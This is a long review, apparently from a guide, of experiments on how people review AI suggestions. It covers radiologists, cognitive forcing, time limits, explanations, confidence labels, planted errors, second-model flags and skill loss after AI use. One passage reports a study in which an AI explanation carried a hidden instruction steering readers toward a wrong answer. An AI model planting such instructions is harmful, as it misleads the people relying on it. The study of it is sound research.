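If the model is better than the reviewer, following it more closely would usually help. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied why experts don't. In the experiment, 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. They gave a probability that each condition was present and decided whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Five senior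 chest radiologists who had not seen the AI's predictions provided the gold standard.

Using only the X-ray, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing the radiologists its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Showing them the clinical history did. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but reduced it when the AI was unsure.

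Ignorance of the AI's abilities doesn't explain this well. The radiologists had read about its performance and seen its output for 50 example patients, and only 16% of those who answered a later survey thought the AI was inaccurate.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly. They worked with odds, where a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and fitted this equation:

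log(odds with AI) = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds without AI)

A perfect reasoner would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (*b* = 1) and their own judgment (*d* = 1). The radiologists' estimated weights were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply the odds by six. Her estimate should rise to 60%, but with the weights Agarwal and colleagues found, it rises to only 32%.

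Besides underweighting the AI's predictions, the radiologists mistakenly treated them as independent of their own. Both were based on the same X-ray, so the same shadow could cause errors in both. A radiologist who counted this shared evidence twice could move in the wrong direction. This helps explain why the AI's predictions sometimes made the radiologists worse. Underweighting alone can't explain it, because even a small adjustment in the right direction is an improvement.

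A data reviewer can easily do the same. If she misreads an ambiguous table heading and then sees that the model chose the same cell, she may feel that the agreement confirms her reading, although the heading may have caused both errors.

These results can be consistent with Dratsch's, where radiologists followed wrong suggestions too readily. A person can give an AI too little weight on average and still follow it in many of the cases where it is wrong. Dratsch's radiologists also overturned nearly a fifth of the right suggestions. The format may matter too, because a single suggested category is easier to adopt outright than a probability.

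Physicians working with a language model may have underused it too. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for diagnosing written cases. According to Sánchez, the physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed good advice that contradicted their first impression or asked the model poor questions, but the trial didn't test these explanations.

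Human and AI judgments together often contain useful information, even when people fail to combine it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal combination of a radiologist's unaided estimate and the AI's would be more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, while the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues in which a method for combining diagnoses from clinicians and language models outperformed either group alone.

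Agarwal and colleagues concluded from how radiologists used the AI's predictions that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, and rarely to a radiologist who does. A researcher building a dataset could similarly accept the records on which the model is confident and have a person extract or label the others from scratch. This would work only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy, which the researcher would have to check on a sample with independent answers.

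## Experiments that change how the review is done

Agarwal and colleagues would mostly avoid showing people AI suggestions. A researcher who still wants a person to check the model's answers can instead change the procedure, for example by hiding each suggestion until the reviewer has given her own answer. A good change makes the reviewer better at telling wrong records from right ones, not just more suspicious.

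### Judging before seeing the suggestion

A reviewer who works out her own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion can compare the two, and she has done at least some of the searching she might otherwise skip. Requiring her to answer first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means adding a step that makes a person think before she can quickly accept a suggestion. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose.

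In an influential early study, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online participants to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary versions, participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. The forcing versions made them answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button if they wanted it.

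| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With forcing, participants rejected 52% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 36% without it, though about half of those rejections led to another wrong answer. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. By subtraction, they must have scored roughly 67% with forcing and 72% without it on the meals the AI got right, so rejecting more correct suggestions cancelled most of the benefit. A participant who accepted every suggestion would have scored 75% overall.

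The three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether people need to form their own answer or whether a delay is enough. Participants found these versions more complex, and they handled the AI's errors best in the versions they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called *need for cognition*, benefited more.

Tests of other forcing steps have had weaker results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three such steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants answered questions about what the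 plan assumed, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. Those who examined assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than those who considered changes, but no group differed significantly from the control group. None of these participants wrote their own draft first, so the experiment provides little evidence about independent judgment.

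*WhoSaidIt* describes how the language-learning company Duolingo put independent judgment into practice. Annotators labelled each text before anyone considered the model's answer. A senior expert then audited some labels at random and reviewed selected cases where the annotator and the model disagreed. The expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it, which should limit overcorrection.

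Duolingo's earlier labels suggest why a model's disagreement is worth checking. When annotators applied a label, they were right more than 90% of the time in eight of the nine categories, but in most categories they missed about half of the texts that should have had it. (These figures come from a sample rich in disagreements, so the annotators probably did better on ordinary texts.) The project had no comparison group that saw the model's suggestions first, so we can't tell how much it helped to have people label first. A labelling job that used to take annotators about two weeks takes about three hours with a model, and a researcher who has people label every record first loses that time saving.

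*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay on grading language models' output, warns that people who grade long answers without help also interpret the criteria differently, overlook information and lose interest. But it cites a 2024 study by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong.

When people answer before seeing an AI's answer, how they review it depends on whether the two match. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's prediction in view. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, close to the AI's own 73%. When the AI agreed with a participant's first answer, the second look took about half as long, and participants almost never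 changed their minds. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who saw it, 87% did not follow the instruction, and all of them had already given the same answer as the AI.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people who were already nearly certain of the answer the AI recommended, and didn't change their estimate, spent a median of 2 seconds on the recommendation. Judging before seeing the AI's answer therefore protects a dataset mainly against errors that the person and the model don't share.

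### More time

If reviewers anchor on an AI's suggestion and move away from it as they think, a short deadline will stop them too close to it. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 47 online workers who predicted whether students would pass a class. After 15 practice cases, the workers made 36 predictions with the AI's answer shown, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight of these cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI answer. The workers rejected 48% of the reversed answers when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, however long they had.

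This looks like better discrimination, but the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of 15 extra seconds runs from less than 2 percentage points to 27. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, suspects the 10% figure is a mistake because it is so low. Collins also objects to calling the workers biased, because the researchers had told them the AI was 85% accurate when it was right in only 58% of the test cases.

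In a larger experiment with 479 workers, Rastogi and colleagues found little evidence that extra time alone helps. When the AI was unsure and wrong, workers who had 25 seconds were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 36.4% for workers who had 18 seconds for every case. Overall accuracy was about 61% in both groups. Collins points out that groups that followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers also followed fewer of its right ones.

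Like Beck and colleagues' slower participants, people who deliberated longer in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. The extra time may not be the cause, because people also take longer over cases they find difficult.

Even a long check may not help a reviewer who can't judge the evidence. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) paid 106 freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to 48 hard two-option questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated the answer, saw GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, or about 16 hours per person. Their final answers were right about 74% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4.

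The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's correct answers and, to a lesser extent, in its wrong ones. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. Their initial estimates did little to protect them from accepting wrong answers, presumably because they knew too little about the subjects to trust those estimates. A reviewer with an emissions table is in a better position because the relevant cell will usually contradict a wrong number.

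### Explanations and sources

The review can also include the model's explanation or evidence. *AI Watchdog* summarizes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 people in total. In these experiments, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

For an emissions figure, a link that opens the report at the right table, with the cell highlighted, would probably meet this condition, because the reviewer would only have to read the number, the unit and the headings. A written explanation of how the model found the value would not meet it, because she would still have to find the table. Even a highlighted cell may do little to help her catch values that break an accounting rule, which Beck and colleagues' participants usually missed.

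An explanation that is convincing but no easier to check may lead people to accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have questioned, because they take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions shown alone with predictions shown with different kinds of explanation. The explanations changed how often people followed the AI but not how accurate their decisions were. People seemed to distinguish right predictions from wrong ones best when they saw no explanation, and they took longest with the most persuasive one.

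Sources may help reviewers more than arguments do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model listed its sources. The model did not explain how those sources supported its answers, so a link to the exact passage might help more.

The format used to explain an AI's prediction affects how long review takes. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, participants' second look took 1.9 times as long with highlighting in the data table as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart, and 4 times as long with a written explanation. All three formats contained the same information.

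### Showing or hiding the model's doubts

If a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, showing it could help the reviewer focus where errors are likely. One of the ordinary versions in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment displayed the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low. Participants did not do significantly better with this display than with the explanation alone.

Rastogi and colleagues had more success when they combined a label with extra time. In their larger experiment, one group had 25 seconds for cases where the AI was unsure and saw a label marking its confidence as low. When the AI was unsure and wrong, this group was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 37.5% for workers who had the same time but no label. Workers who saw no AI predictions were right in 61.8% of these cases, so the label recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.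 The labelled group's overall accuracy, 61.9%, was not significantly higher than the other groups'.

A label can't flag errors the model makes with confidence, but withholding it can also mislead reviewers. Workers who had more time for doubtful cases, but no label to explain why, agreed with the AI's confident predictions 84% of the time, compared with 88% for workers who had 18 seconds for every case. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the workers given extra time without a label may have thought the AI was worse than it was.

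A further step would be to hide doubtful suggestions. This is attractive because workers who saw no predictions did much better on cases where the AI's doubtful suggestions were wrong. But hiding a suggestion also removes the help it gives when it is right. Agarwal and colleagues' proposal is based on similar reasoning.

Hiding doubtful suggestions could also make reviewers more willing to say they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points and the share of questions that people declined to answer by about 16. A reviewer who says she doesn't know has at least identified a record that needs a specialist. But reviewers who know the doubtful suggestions are hidden might assume all the visible ones are correct, much as Lyell and colleagues' students seemed to trust the absence of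 an alert.

### Planting errors and giving feedback

Seeded errors can keep a reviewer attentive as well as measure her catch rate. Airport security uses a version of this method called *threat image projection*. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and then tells the screener whether she caught it. She gets regular feedback, and she sees more targets than real luggage contains, which should counteract the prevalence effect.

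Planted targets helped people find rare ones in the experiments by Becker, Epping and their colleagues. But Becker's planted displays added a fifth to the students' work, and Epping's cell labellers raised more false alarms.

Those false alarms could undo the benefit. The earlier reviewer had a 60% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. If planted errors make her flag records more readily, but no better at telling wrong records from correct ones, then under signal detection theory a rise in her catch rate to 67% would raise her false-alarm rate to about 7.2%. With 4% of the records wrong at the start, and every flagged record changed, her review would leave 8.3% of them wrong instead of 6.4%. A researcher could try to prevent this by also planting records known to be correct and telling the reviewer when she wrongly rejects one.

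In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) similarly recommend building deliberate errors into hiring software and pointing them out when people overlook them, because experiencing an error seems to change behaviour more than hearing that errors are possible. They did not test this themselves.

### Responsibility and required steps

Kupfer and colleagues tested whether people check more carefully when they are responsible for the decision. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, twice chose five of ten job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. One group read that the law required them to verify the dashboard's assessments and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

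These participants felt more responsible than the control group, but they did not check significantly more. They averaged 4.16 suitable applicants out of five in the first task and 4.19 in the second, while the control group averaged 4.10 and 4.46. A third group read a warning about system errors and opened more pages in the dashboard, but did not choose significantly better either. Every group averaged above four out of five, so the tasks may have been too easy to show a benefit.

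The type of responsibility may also matter. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people performed better when held responsible for how they made a decision, but not when held responsible for its outcome. A research group could apply this by asking reviewers to show the evidence behind a random sample of their decisions.

People can reject good advice because they worry about how they look to others. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), this worry made participants follow an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew the AI was 85% accurate, but when they rejected its recommendations, their own answers were right only about 25% of the time.

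Higher stakes haven't reliably helped either. In *Raising the Stakes*, people with more at stake took longer but tended, if anything, to follow wrong advice more often. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, wrong advice made people less accurate, and higher stakes didn't significantly change the size of that drop.

A required step doesn't depend on the reviewer's motivation, but it helps only if the reviewer can't complete it without checking. Berzak and colleagues' students had to delete a mark beside every word they approved, and their labels were still biased towards the output of the parser they had seen. Beck and colleagues required reviewers to type only when they rejected a value, so accepting a value was easier. A researcher could avoid both problems by requiring reviewers to record the page, row and column for every value, whether they accept it or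 change it. This would take longer, but probably less time than extracting every value again.

### A second model that points out possible errors

A second model could check the first model's answers for errors and flag them for the reviewer. Ratings from other models served a similar purpose for physicians in the trial with ChatGPT-5.1.

Recchia and colleagues gave half of their participants six GPT-4-written questions with each of GPT-4's answers, to guide their research. Participants who got the questions were right 73% of the time and those who didn't 74%, not a significant difference. In the first of two waves of participants, those who got the questions did slightly but significantly worse.

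The guidance was often poor. For the answers GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts thought only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A participant with 20 minutes could easily have spent most of that time on the other questions. Because GPT-4 produced both the answers and the guidance, the guidance may have reflected the misunderstandings behind its errors.

In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues used the older GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. People who could question the model were right 69% of the time, compared with 73% for people who also saw its arguments for both possible answers. Seeing both sides may have helped a little, but always accepting the model's answers would have worked about as well.

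A second model that flags records would also raise false alarms. Suppose 40 of 1,000 records are wrong, and the second model flags 70% of the wrong records and 10% of the correct ones. It flags 28 wrong records and 96 correct ones, so more than three-quarters of its flags are false alarms.

The flags can still be useful if the reviewer checks only the 124 flagged records. About 23% of these are wrong, which is well above her break-even point of 7.7%. If she still catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 5% of correct records, she will fix about 17 errors and create about 5. The error rate across all 1,000 records would fall from 4% to 2.8%, whereas checking every record would raise it to 6.4%.

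This example assumes that she judges flagged records as well as she judges others. If she trusts the flags too much and wrongly changes more than 17.5% of the correct records that were flagged, she will do more harm than good. She also never sees the 12 errors that the second model missed, some of which are probably errors that both models tend to make.

### The changes compared

Most of these experiments cover people's first hour or so with a new procedure, so the effects in this table may fade or grow over thousands of records. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using it. "No figure" means that the evidence described here doesn't include a number.

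| Change | Catch rate | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing, including answering first | Up from 36% to 52% | Up from roughly 28% to 33% | 30 seconds per case in one version; a full unaided judgment when people answer first |
| More time | Up from 48% to 67% in a small experiment; little change in a larger one | Little change in the small experiment; higher among people who deliberated longer | 15 extra seconds per case |
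| Explanations | Up only when they make checking easier than redoing the task | No figure | Second look 1.9 to 4 times as long |
| Listed sources | Up, by an unknown amount | No figure | No figure |
| Confidence labels | Right answers on the AI's doubtful errors up from 37.5% to 43.8% | Little change | No figure |
| Hiding doubtful suggestions | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Planted errors with feedback | Up for rare targets | Up among cell labellers | A fifth more items in one experiment |
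| Responsibility for the decision | No significant change in choices | No figure, but image concerns made people reject more good advice | No significant change |
| Typing a correction after each rejection | Down | Down | No figure |
| Location required for every value | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Research questions written by the model | No significant change in accuracy | No figure | No figure |
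| Flags from a second model | No figure | No figure | No figure |

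## Studies of judgment after the suggestions are gone

A researcher who has reviewed thousands of a model's labels will eventually have to judge without them, for example when she writes the codebook for a new project or builds the gold standard for testing the next model. Most experiments on review don't test reviewers after removing the suggestions, so they can't show how well she will judge on her own.

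### The comparison these studies need

Measuring an after-effect requires an assisted phase, a later unaided phase, and a control group that does the same work without AI in both phases. Without the control group, a researcher might mistake the loss of a useful tool for a decline in the reviewer's judgment. Suppose a reviewer labels 92% of texts correctly with AI suggestions and 84% once they are gone. If the control group also scores 84% in the second phase, there is no after-effect, and the eight-point drop only reflects how much the suggestions were helping. If the control group scores 88%, the after-effect is −4 points.

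A negative after-effect can appear even when both groups improve. If both would have scored 80% at the start, the reviewers have improved by four points and the control group by eight. The reviewers missed some practice but kept the skill they had. To tell missed practice from lost skill, researchers also need to test both groups before the first phase.

Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that control groups keep changing too. If the gap between the groups has closed a month later, the reviewers may have recovered, or the control group may have forgotten what it learned. They also argue against reducing the result to one score, because the same period of work with AI can improve a person's judgment on some cases and harm it on others.

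### Learning the AI's systematic error

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used this design to test whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after it has gone. Participants looked at pictures of 2,500 dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. Half of the participants learned that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive, and the other half learned the reverse. A simulated AI labelled all samples correctly except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always labelled incorrectly. These made up a sixth of the samples.

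In the second of three experiments, 100 people recruited online classified 60 samples with the AI's labels in view and then 25 without them. A control group of 99 classified all 85 without labels. On the type of sample the AI had trouble with, the first group was wrong 35% of the time while the labels were in view, compared with 6% for the control group. After the labels were removed, the error rates were 18% and 5%.

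The mistake also spread to new cases. Five of the last 25 samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither answer was right. People who had worked with the AI gave the answer that matched its bias for an average of 2.9 of the five, compared with 2.2 in the control group.

Errors like these would barely raise the overall error rate. If a sixth of future samples are of the problem type, 13 extra errors per 100 of those samples would add only about two errors per 100 samples overall. But the extra errors are all in the same direction, so they would distort an estimate more than the same number of random errors.

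People could learn the AI's mistake because it followed a rule. If the AI had been wrong on a random sixth of the samples, there would have been no pattern to learn. Language models that extract data often make errors that follow a rule, such as taking the same wrong row from every table with a certain layout. A reviewer who keeps accepting these errors could start to think that row is correct.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that remained. People may have learned a new dividing line between positive and negative samples, or they may have stopped looking closely and needed time to start again. Their third experiment, with 197 people and 40 samples in each phase, fits the first explanation better. People who began with the AI got the problem type wrong 37% of the time with its labels and 33% without them, and their errors did not fall significantly during the unaided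 phase. But both phases took place in one session, so a new dividing line might not have lasted until the next day.

The third experiment also found that starting without the AI didn't protect people from its wrong suggestions. They got 7% of the problem samples wrong on their own, but 37% after the AI's labels appeared. Training reviewers by having them label a batch unaided may therefore not keep them from following wrong suggestions later.

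Glickman and Sharot found the same tendency with other tasks and algorithms, including a popular image generator. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, they report that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI become more biased themselves. A feedback loop forms when these people's judgments are used to train another model, as would happen if a research group trained a model on the labels it had reviewed.

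### Better on some cases, worse on others

Working with a biased AI can also have mixed after-effects. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment by Vicente and others in which 86 medical students did the tissue task, some with the biased AI and some without. In the unaided phase, the students who had worked with the AI got 26% of the samples wrong for the type on which it was biased, compared with 1% in the control group. They made almost no errors on the other types, compared with about 2% in the control group. When samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, they chose the answer that matched the AI's bias 76% of the time, compared with 39% in the control group.

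At these rates, the loss outweighs the gain if the problem type makes up more than about 7% of the cases the students later judge. The gain is uncertain, though, because both groups made hardly any errors on the other types. The published tests also treated each student's answers as if they came from different people, which makes results look more certain than they are.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues suggest that a single change could have produced both the gain and the loss. For some students, more dark cells meant disease. The AI labeled their samples positive at 40% dark cells and negative at 30%, as if the dividing line were between those values instead of at 50%. A student who adopts that line will misclassify samples with 40% dark cells, but she will find samples with 60% easier to classify because they are now further from the line. In signal detection terms, her threshold has moved,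 but she may be just as good at telling the samples apart.

If so, the harm may be easy to repair. A reviewer who draws the line in the wrong place may only need to be reminded of the rule and shown a few borderline cases.

### Warnings about AI error

An easier remedy is to tell people beforehand that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, in three experiments with the same task. Participants again classified 60 samples with the AI's labels and 25 without. In the first experiment, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80% were correct. In the other two, the warning was only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment added a group that read the warning but never saw the AI's labels.

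The table gives the share of the AI's problem type that each group got wrong:

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Unaided phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 students) | Told that 20% of the advice was wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | Told that 80% was correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Told neither | 29% | 19% |
| Second (198 people online) | Warned | 17% | about 14% |
| | Not warned | about 30% | about 28% |
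| Third (243 people online) | Warned | 32% | 15% |
| | Not warned | 35% | 24% |
| | Warned, but worked without AI | 4% | 6% |

People who received a warning made fewer errors than those who didn't in every comparison, but the evidence that the warning helped is weaker than this pattern suggests. In the first experiment, the three groups did not differ significantly in the unaided phase. In the second, the warning had a significant effect across the two phases combined. In the third, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly in either phase. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped in this experiment because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that never saw the AI's labels. But the warned group still made more than twice as many errors as the group that never saw the labels, and the experiment may have been too small to confirm this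 difference.

A warning probably reduces the after-effect but doesn't remove it. It also did not significantly change how people classified the ambiguous samples. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy, but the groups that read "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ significantly from each other.

Most participants knew that the AI was fallible. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who saw its labels said they had noticed errors, with or without a warning. On average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Like Skitka's students in the flight simulator, they followed the AI's mistakes without overestimating its reliability. None of these warnings identified which samples the AI got wrong. A researcher who has learned from a pilot that her model confuses two categories could warn reviewers about those categories,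 which would be more useful.

### Lost practice and lower persistence

Using an AI that makes no mistakes can also leave a person with less practice, or with less patience for working alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants worked on fractions or reading comprehension with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where they could get the answer by asking. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

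| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved by control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but the AI could help weak participants meet that threshold. They fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. Because wrong answers carried no penalty, they interpret skipping as a sign that people had become less willing to try. The difference in skipping was significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second.

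The way people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they mainly asked for answers. This group later solved 65% of the problems on their own, while those who mainly asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although they had scored about the same on the test beforehand.

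A reviewer gets the model's answer without asking, so she is more like Liu's participants who wanted answers than those who wanted hints. But she has to check the answer, while the participants could just copy it. The researchers paid people the same amount however many problems they solved and tested them minutes after taking the AI away, so some of the skipping may reflect passing annoyance.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested people before, during and after they had access to AI to distinguish lost practice from lost skill. The 124 participants arranged six objects in order according to logical rules. During the middle phase, two of the three groups could give up a few points to learn where one object belonged.

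All three groups got faster from the first phase to the last. People without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. At most, the help made people improve less. The evidence for this is weak, since even the largest difference between groups passes only a lenient statistical test, and the groups ended up equally accurate. Improvement depended more on how long people worked on each puzzle alone before asking for help than on how often they asked. People also scored higher with the AI than they would on their own.

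The most widely cited evidence of harm to learning is weaker than it first appeared. In a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high-school classes practised mathematics with a plain chatbot, a version designed as a tutor, or no AI, and then all took an exam without AI. On a 100-point scale, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by about 14 points and lowered exam scores by about 5. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data with methods suited to a sample of only 44 classrooms. Their 95% confidence interval for the plain chatbot's effect on exam scores runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 1.5, so it may have done no harm. The tutor raised practice scores by 36 points and left exam scores almost unchanged. Large gains in practice were therefore a poor guide to how well students could work alone a few minutes later.

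The best-known evidence on professionals comes from hospitals. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The doctors had used AI in their ordinary work for weeks or months, far longer than the participants in any of these experiments had. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and changes in the patients, the doctors' workload or the way they approached an examination without AI could also have lowered the detection rate.

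### Suggestions as good examples

People can also learn from an AI's work when the work is good. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught 2,003 people five principles of clear professional writing, then divided them into three groups. One group practised by rewriting a cover letter alone, and another rewrote it with an AI tool. The third group could only read a version of the letter that the AI had rewritten. Everyone then rewrote a different letter without AI.

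The people who had only read the AI's version wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.37 standard deviations, despite spending about three minutes less. They did as well as those who had practised with the tool. Among those who came back a day later, the advantage over practising alone was still 0.32 standard deviations. A language model scored the letters, but human judges who compared them in pairs also preferred the letters by people who had seen the example.

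Practising alone may have been a weak comparison. In an earlier experiment in the same series, people who had practised alone did no better a day later than people who had not practised at all. Someone who labels hundreds of texts from scratch and never finds out which labels were wrong may not learn much either. If so, a control group that labels this way would set a low standard in a study of review.

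Reading a model's correct label beside a text is somewhat like reading the rewritten letter, so a novice reviewer could plausibly learn the categories this way. The benefit may depend on how much the answer reveals. Lira and colleagues note that a finished letter shows the principles behind it, while the final answer to a mathematics problem often doesn't show the steps that led to it. By the same reasoning, a reviewer should learn more from a label with the relevant phrase highlighted than from a bare number extracted from an emissions table.

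A third possibility is that people gain or lose very little. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to work out what was wrong at a fictional business and write to their boss about it. Some had an AI assistant. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the case without AI, including one about the root cause. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than the others.

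The assistant raised the task scores of participants with less education by 1.24 standard deviations, and they kept a small part of that advantage, scoring 0.17 higher on the questions that followed. These questions tested how well participants understood the case they had just worked on, so a new case might have given a different result. People who used the assistant heavily did much better on the questions if they had also put sustained effort into the task, but the more diligent participants might have done better anyway.

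Little of this evidence extends beyond a day. One exception is an experiment by Corbett and Tangen, reanalysed by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues. In it, 375 people who held a strong misconception about psychology talked to an AI or read a textbook correction. A conversation in which the AI argued against the misconception weakened it more than a neutral conversation did, and the difference remained two months later. What people learn from an AI can therefore last, at least when it explains why they are wrong.

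### Evaluating an AI's solutions in a university course

In most of these experiments, the AI advised or helped people with their own task, whereas a reviewer judges the AI's work. The closest test of reviewing itself is *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas, 2026), an experiment that ran through a semester of a university algorithms course.

The 220 students had six homework assignments with four exercises each. Everyone solved the first three exercises. Half of the students also solved the fourth and hardest exercise themselves, while the other half had ChatGPT solve it and then graded the solution. For this exercise, the instructors had chosen problems that ChatGPT consistently got wrong. The graders had to find any errors, judge whether each was minor or fatal, and explain why. The two halves swapped roles after the midterm exam.

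The students who had been evaluating solutions averaged 60.7 out of 101 on the midterm, and those who had been solving problems averaged 61.8. On the final exam, the students who had evaluated solutions since the midterm averaged 59.1 out of 113, and the others averaged 58.2. Neither difference was significant. The groups also did not differ significantly on two exam questions that required the same reasoning as a fourth exercise given earlier, but most students scored zero on the midterm question, so a difference there would have been hard to detect.

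This is encouraging for people who review, but it doesn't prove that reviewing teaches as much as doing the work. The 95% confidence interval for the midterm includes a loss of up to 4.8 points from evaluating solutions, even though only one exercise in four differed. All the students kept solving the other three, which is practice that a reviewer who never labels anything from scratch doesn't get. By the final exam, each student had done both kinds of exercise, which would tend to make the groups more alike.

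The students' task was also much more demanding than ordinary review. Almost every solution contained a serious error, students had to explain it in writing, and teaching assistants graded the explanations. Someone who clicks "accept" on a run of correct records explains no errors and receives no grades. If evaluating the solutions taught the students as much as solving the problems did, the explanations and the grading may be the reason.

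### Feedback and known errors

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) helps explain why the grading might matter. Kahneman and Klein concluded that an experienced person's quick judgments deserve trust only if the situation contains regular cues to the right answer and the person has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those cues. A chess player meets both conditions, but someone who picks individual shares for the long term doesn't, and may grow more confident over the years without getting better.

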